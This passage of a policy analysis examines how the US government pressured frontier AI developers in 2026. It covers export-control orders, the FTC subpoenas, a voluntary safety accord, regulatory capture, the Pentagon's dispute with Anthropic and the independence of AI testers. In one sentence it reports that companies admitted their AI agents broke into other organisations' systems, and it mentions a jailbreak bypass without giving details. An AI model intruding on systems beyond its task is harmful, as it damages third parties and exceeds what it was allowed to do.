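| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

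These dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. A journalist can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor is competent. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, and the standards due in January are internal. A company could meet every deadline without changing how it trains, uses or releases a model.

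An auditor with enough access could still make a difference by examining models used only inside the company. The change may be small for Anthropic, which already lets METR review its risk reports, and larger for a company without such an arrangement. But if METR's current estimate of the pace of progress holds, the length of tasks that AI models can complete will double between the signing of the accord and its last deadline.

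### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used its existing powers to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation began in summer 2026, and in mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

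A subpoena can produce much better evidence than a voluntary framework, though it does not stop a model. California gets only summaries of the risks from internal models, whereas the FTC can demand the documents behind them. But the FTC could not punish a company for deception if the company honestly described a dangerous model, and it would have fewer broken promises to act on if the company had promised little.

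Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic said the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. This statement is a forecast, and may also be a warning to the company's investors, but it does not yet show that the FTC has made any model safer.

### What companies did differently

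| Step | Legal power over the companies | Change in the companies' conduct | Time | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview, April | None. Anthropic chose it. | About 50 partners got access instead of the public | About two months until the public got Fable 5 | Release |
| Objection to more Mythos partners, April | None | Anthropic waited, then added more partners than planned | Six weeks at most | Release |
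| CAISI agreements, May | None | Three more developers agreed to early tests | Ongoing | Testing before release |
| Executive order, 2 June | None | None required | 60 days to design the process | Release |
| Export-control letter, 12 June | Export law | Anthropic withdrew two models and added a filter | 90 minutes to comply, 18 days until the controls ended | Release, and internal use by foreign staff |
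| GPT-5.6 request, June | None | OpenAI replaced an open launch with a limited one | 12 days | Release |
| Approval of partner lists, July | None known | Companies reportedly needed approval for new partners | Unknown | Release |
| Testing framework, August | None | Unknown | Unpublished five weeks later | Testing before release |
| Accord, September | None | Companies promised monitoring teams, auditors and controls | 93 to 124 days until the deadlines | Safety management |
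| FTC subpoenas, confirmed in October | Consumer protection law | Two companies have to produce documents | Ongoing | Evidence about past conduct |

Anthropic itself imposed the longest restriction of the year. Only the export-control letter legally required a company to withhold a model, and it affected internal use only because export law applies to foreign employees. None of these steps is known to have delayed a training run.

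The steps also focused on hacking. Officials noticed that danger, gained early access to some models and acted within days, far faster than any government did on asbestos or PFOA. They did much less about AI systems that automate AI research or escape their developers' control. Even the steps against hacking were poorly targeted in June, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things.

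### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It says the order against Anthropic showed every developer what might happen to a company that refused a request, and that OpenAI limited its launch two weeks later.

Kessler's testimony supports the think tank, though officials can point out that no rule made OpenAI wait. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kessler signs off on export controls, so a company that hears this from him has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

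However, the word "system" overstates how organized this was. A licensing system normally has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, and it covers everyone who does the same thing. The public evidence from June and July concerns only two companies and their most capable models. They faced something closer to permission without rules, which is harder to plan for than a licence and easier to abuse. As an example of such abuse, the Center for American Progress imagines a government secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other party's.

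Some critics suspect that politics explains the June order, because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. OpenAI's experience is some evidence that capability mattered too. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model of similar strength although it had a Pentagon contract, but they treated it more gently, making a request before the launch instead of issuing an order after it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

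### Would it lose the AI race?

In mid-July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. The Next Web reports that Sacks called this "concerning". He wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States bogged itself down.

The June delays cannot explain Kimi K3's strength. Both American models were already back or cleared for release when Kimi K3 appeared, and researchers can keep working while sales are paused. Eighteen days is also short compared with a lead of three to eight months. A delay may even protect the lead a little, because Chinese developers can't train on an American model's answers until they have access to it.

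The loss of customers' trust is a bigger worry. A business in Germany or India that built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening without warning, and Lutnick's later letter did not protect it from losing access again. Spencer Fane now advises companies to consider requiring AI suppliers to show that they can switch to another model. For some foreign customers, the obvious backup is an open Chinese model, which no government can take away and whose developer cannot monitor how they use it. If enough customers made that choice, the June order would have moved AI use to the models that are hardest to control.

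### The missing comparison

Measuring what the pressure achieved requires knowing what the companies would have done without it. For GPT-5.6 this is fairly clear, because Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed the plan at the government's request. It is less clear that the order against Anthropic made OpenAI agree, because according to Axios's source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

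Anthropic would probably have fixed the Amazon bypass anyway, since it had built its safeguards on the assumption that people would keep finding jailbreaks. It might have done so in a few days while Fable 5 stayed available, or it might have decided that such a minor finding didn't justify blocking more harmless requests. It is even harder to judge whether government pressure produced the accord, because by September the companies had admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and California already had a law requiring published safety frameworks. Either could have led the same companies to make the same promises.

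The absence of a disaster during the 18 days Fable 5 was withdrawn tells us almost nothing about whether the order worked. Suppose the chance of a serious attack in that period was 1% with Fable 5 available and 0.5% with it withdrawn. Then the chance of no attack was 99% without the order and 99.5% with it. On the same invented figures, the order would have been worth $5 million if an attack would have cost $1 billion, and $5 billion if it would have cost $1 trillion. People may therefore disagree about the order because they assume different amounts of damage from an attack.

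Secrecy also biases the evidence, because the public knows only about requests that leaked or that a company chose to mention. Officials may have persuaded other developers to delay or change a model without anyone reporting it, so the public record may understate their influence. It may also overstate how readily companies comply, if some ignored requests that never became public. The government could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing each request some months later, along with the release plan the company had before receiving it.

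## Does having few companies strengthen or weaken the regulator?

In 2026, the US government could delay GPT-5.6 with a request because it had to persuade only one company. But when there are few companies, each can also bargain with the government on its own terms, and officials can single one out for punishment.

### A short list of people to call

An agency would need only 50 people to place ten inspectors at each of the five leading developers. It could also learn a lot from a few conversations. In July 2026 Sam Altman planned to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on OpenAI's coming models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). On 12 September the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).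 Several hundred companies would be unlikely to do the same.

The companies are also rivals that understand the technology, so officials can hear informed people disagree. In July, when the administration was considering limits on open-weight models, the chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter defending such models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, had not signed when Masnick (2026) wrote *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

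### Why the same companies are hard to confront

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If an order to withdraw a model cut that value by a tenth, shareholders would lose $175 billion, and many of them would complain to Congress. A regulator might hesitate to give that order even if it had clear legal authority.

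Officials also rely on the companies to explain the technology, and the companies choose what to emphasise. If five developers share information voluntarily and one stops, the agency no longer gets information from a fifth of the industry, which may include the developer with the most dangerous model.

Having so few companies makes it tempting for the government to negotiate with them instead of writing a rule. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the government was discussing voluntary release standards with them by early July. By October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies as the creators of a national self-governing structure. Negotiation is faster than legislation, but when the government needs a company's cooperation, the company can ask for something in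 return.

### What the companies' leaders have asked for

Over five weeks in June and July 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing before release and a single US-led body that could restrict access to dangerous models. The leaders differed over how much power the government should have.

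- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory third-party tests for models above a threshold of computing power. They would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.
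- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. It would vet models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. The industry would pay for it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).
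- Altman urged Congress in early June to reject pre-release approvals and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

OpenAI's position then changed quickly. By September it was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluations of models before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also endorsed a measure requiring third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

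The leaders spoke out again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Amodei suggested requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed no new law since the September appeals.

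In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The wait would instead slow the process by which each model helps build its successor, while people could keep using the model for other things.

### Would the rules help the companies that want them?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that compliance is a fixed cost that only big laboratories can absorb. If tests, audits and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion and all of it at a start-up earning $50 million.

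A threshold removes most of that problem. Amodei's June plan would exempt developers below a set amount of computing power, and California reserves its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. A company just above California's threshold would bear the largest burden relative to its revenue, because the hypothetical $50 million cost would take about a tenth of it.

Sacks has a better point about the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Lawmakers would have to specify when adapting a large model makes a business responsible for it. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially downloadable ones with few safeguards. Exempting small models would weaken the charge of regulatory capture but leave that danger in place.

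The proposals can be compared by what each would cost its supporters and what it might gain them.

| Proposal | Burden on the leading companies | Possible benefit to them |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release (all three) | Cost and delay | Smaller rivals pay similar costs from less revenue, unless the law exempts them |
| Government power to block a model (Amodei) | A company could lose its main product | A statute could replace improvised orders |
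| 60-to-90-day wait (Amodei) | Slower research | Rivals may have to wait too |
| Industry-funded standards body (Hassabis) | Fees and inspections | Influence over the standards |
| Shared limits on capability (Altman and Brockman) | No company could sell anything above the limit | No rival could either |
| State laws and liability stay in force (Amodei) | Several sets of rules, and lawsuits | Very little |

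Replacing improvised orders has a real benefit. After the Fable 5 order, AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation called his crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*).

The wait's effect on the leader would depend on which models it covers. Suppose one company is 60 days ahead of another and the wait is 75 days. If both must wait after finishing a model, the leader stays 60 days ahead. If the wait covers only models that advance the frontier, the leader would fall behind. It would finish its model on day 0 but could not use it for research until day 75. The follower would finish a similar model on day 60 and could use it at once, 15 days before the leader.

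Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it handicaps the leader. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In September, Sacks had challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic has now partly met that challenge, but the 14 days are at most a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose, and better protection for its model weights also serves its commercial interest.

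The last row of the table is harder to explain as capture. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei instead argues that a federal law should be a floor that states can exceed, and that complying with it "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

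A company's support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would hurt the company. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or merely self-interested. If a rule would help the company, a sincere one might support it 90% of the time and a self-interested one 80%, so support raises the chance that the company is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If the rule would hurt the company, those figures might be 60% and 10%, and support would raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

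That reasoning is weaker when the rule is unlikely to pass, because then companies risk very little by supporting it. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the leaders' warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Berkowitz suggests another motive, that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The proposals also leave much undecided. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five companies and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

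Employees called for a slower pace before the chief executives did. Their open letter on pacing came out in July with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Employees who own shares would gain from some of the same rules as their employers, but a public letter signed by that many people is hard to dismiss as a lobbying plan.

A proposal can also serve both the company and the public. Anthropic sells only closed models, so it would gain from limits on open ones, but the public could also gain, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Legislators still have to judge the rule by its effects. Knowing the supporter's motive mostly helps them find exemptions that favor the company.

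### Money and people who change employers

Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's June proposals, which included giving the government power to block Anthropic's own models. Total lobbying or political spending would therefore be weak evidence of regulatory capture by itself, because it would combine money spent to strengthen rules with money spent to weaken them. Better evidence would be a company's draft wording in a final law, and proof that it let the company avoid a duty its rivals had to meet.

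Staff movements should be interpreted with the same care. Eighteen people wrote or advised on Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' November Carnegie report about California's law. Two now work for frontier developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. Ball also co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models. Michael Chen went to work for the state of California, and two others went to the funder Coefficient Giving. All five finished their work on the report before they moved.

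These moves show that companies, governments and research organisations hire from the same small group of specialists, but not that anyone softened a recommendation in the hope of a job. To show that, a critic would need to know when the job talks began and whether the advice then changed. The risk exists even if nobody acts on it, because a young official who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason not to make enemies there.

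The shared background also makes people trust the specialists less. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from it. That makes it harder to staff a regulator, since most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or alongside one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Capture makes a regulator too friendly to companies. A government can also use its power against a company for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk, and this is easy when there are few companies.

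The clearest example began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

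The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might change or withdraw a tool during an operation. But the same control makes a closed model safer to release than an open one. If military customers penalise developers for keeping that control, one part of the government will discourage a precaution that another part may want to require.

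The dispute also shows that a large company can challenge the government in court. Anthropic could afford to sue under two laws and continue after a defeat, whereas a small developer facing the same designation might have had to drop its limits on military use. Other developers may still conclude that setting such limits is expensive.

### Who directs the government's testers

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, which it described as an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

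This is evidence of a risk to CAISI's independence, but there is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result. A direct line to the White House could be useful if a test found an urgent danger. But the White House negotiates with the developers and promotes data centres, so it has reasons to prefer some results to others. An informal channel leaves few records, so improper pressure would be hard to detect, and honest testers would find it hard to prove that nobody had pressured them.

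This would also hurt the companies, because a favourable CAISI assessment is worth less to a developer if customers think the administration ordered it.

### Keeping models from British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, but said it was working with the government to give international partners access as quickly as possible.

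Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) links the request to concern about cybersecurity. A government could reasonably want to fix its own networks before more people get a powerful hacking tool. The White House also asked for a delay, not a complete ban on British testing.

The delay still matters if it lasts until the model is on sale, because a late finding can't affect the decision to release it. Suppose American and British testers each have a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, and work independently. Together they would find it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for the Americans alone. The gain would be smaller if both used similar methods, but the British institute is experienced and well funded. It can test an open Chinese model such as Kimi K3 at any time, but has to wait for permission to test a closed model from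 an ally.

The request was easy to make because two companies controlled the models that mattered. With so few companies to persuade, a government can get them to refuse a test as well as to accept one.

### When customers choose a foreign model

American authority over a few developers is less useful if their customers can switch to foreign models. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the US companies using Chinese open-weight models, according to a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) attributes their use to low cost, easy customisation and good performance. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

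A US regulator can reach the businesses that use these models, and CAISI can test the models. It can't inspect how a Chinese company trained them. Suppose a rule halves the risk of misuse from each American model's user, from 2 units to 1, while a user of a foreign model without safeguards poses 4 units. If a share *s* of users switches, the average risk becomes

(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 4 = 1 + 3*s*.

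The rule does more harm than good if more than a third of users switch. Most ordinary businesses pose no such risk whichever model they use, so the users who matter here are potential attackers, who are the most likely to switch.

The calculation covers only misuse. The danger that a frontier developer loses control of an unreleased model does not depend on which models companies such as Airbnb use, and the concentration of developers in one country still greatly helps its regulator address that danger. Foreign developers may later reach the same level, which is why Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The White House has taken a small step towards cooperation with China by moving to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, according to Amodei.

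### When agreeing to slow down looks like a cartel

Four or five companies could in principle agree to slow down, which a hundred could not. But competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to restrict what they sell. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

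The subscribers' worry is reasonable even if their case is weak. Companies that coordinate a slowdown could also use it to avoid competing on price and quality, and customers would find it hard to tell whether they were doing so. But executives who say the same thing in public have not necessarily agreed to act together.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for instance, that companies may exchange the details of a jailbreak but not their release dates. A statute would avoid much of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

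### Features that would protect a regulator

Different weaknesses need different protections.

| Weakness | Feature that addresses it | What it would not solve |
|---|---|---|
| The companies hold most of the expertise | The regulator's own technical staff, on competitive pay | Staff still need a legal right to see the companies' records |
| The agency depends on the companies' goodwill or on a yearly budget fight | Secure funding, such as a compulsory levy set by law | A president could still appoint a compliant director |
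| The White House directs the testers | Independent appointment for a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct | Courts might let a president dismiss the director anyway |
| Officials bargain with companies separately or punish one of them | Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal | Companies may influence the criteria |

A waiting period before officials can join a company they have regulated would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it might also deter some of the specialists a regulator most needs. Even with all these features, the agency would need agreements with other governments to have authority over a foreign developer.

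The current proposals have different gaps. Hassabis's body would have technical staff and money, but because the industry would fund it, someone outside the industry would have to appoint its leaders and set the fees. Amodei's plan has explicit protections against arbitrary decisions. The SAFE bill would leave the power to block a model with the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. If Congress wants a secretary to have that power in an emergency, it could make any blocking order expire after a few weeks unless an independent panel confirmed it.

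Published criteria would be the quickest of the four features to introduce, because they need no new agency and little money. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, it could have said what the company had to fix, who would check the repair and when the order would end, without revealing how the jailbreak worked.
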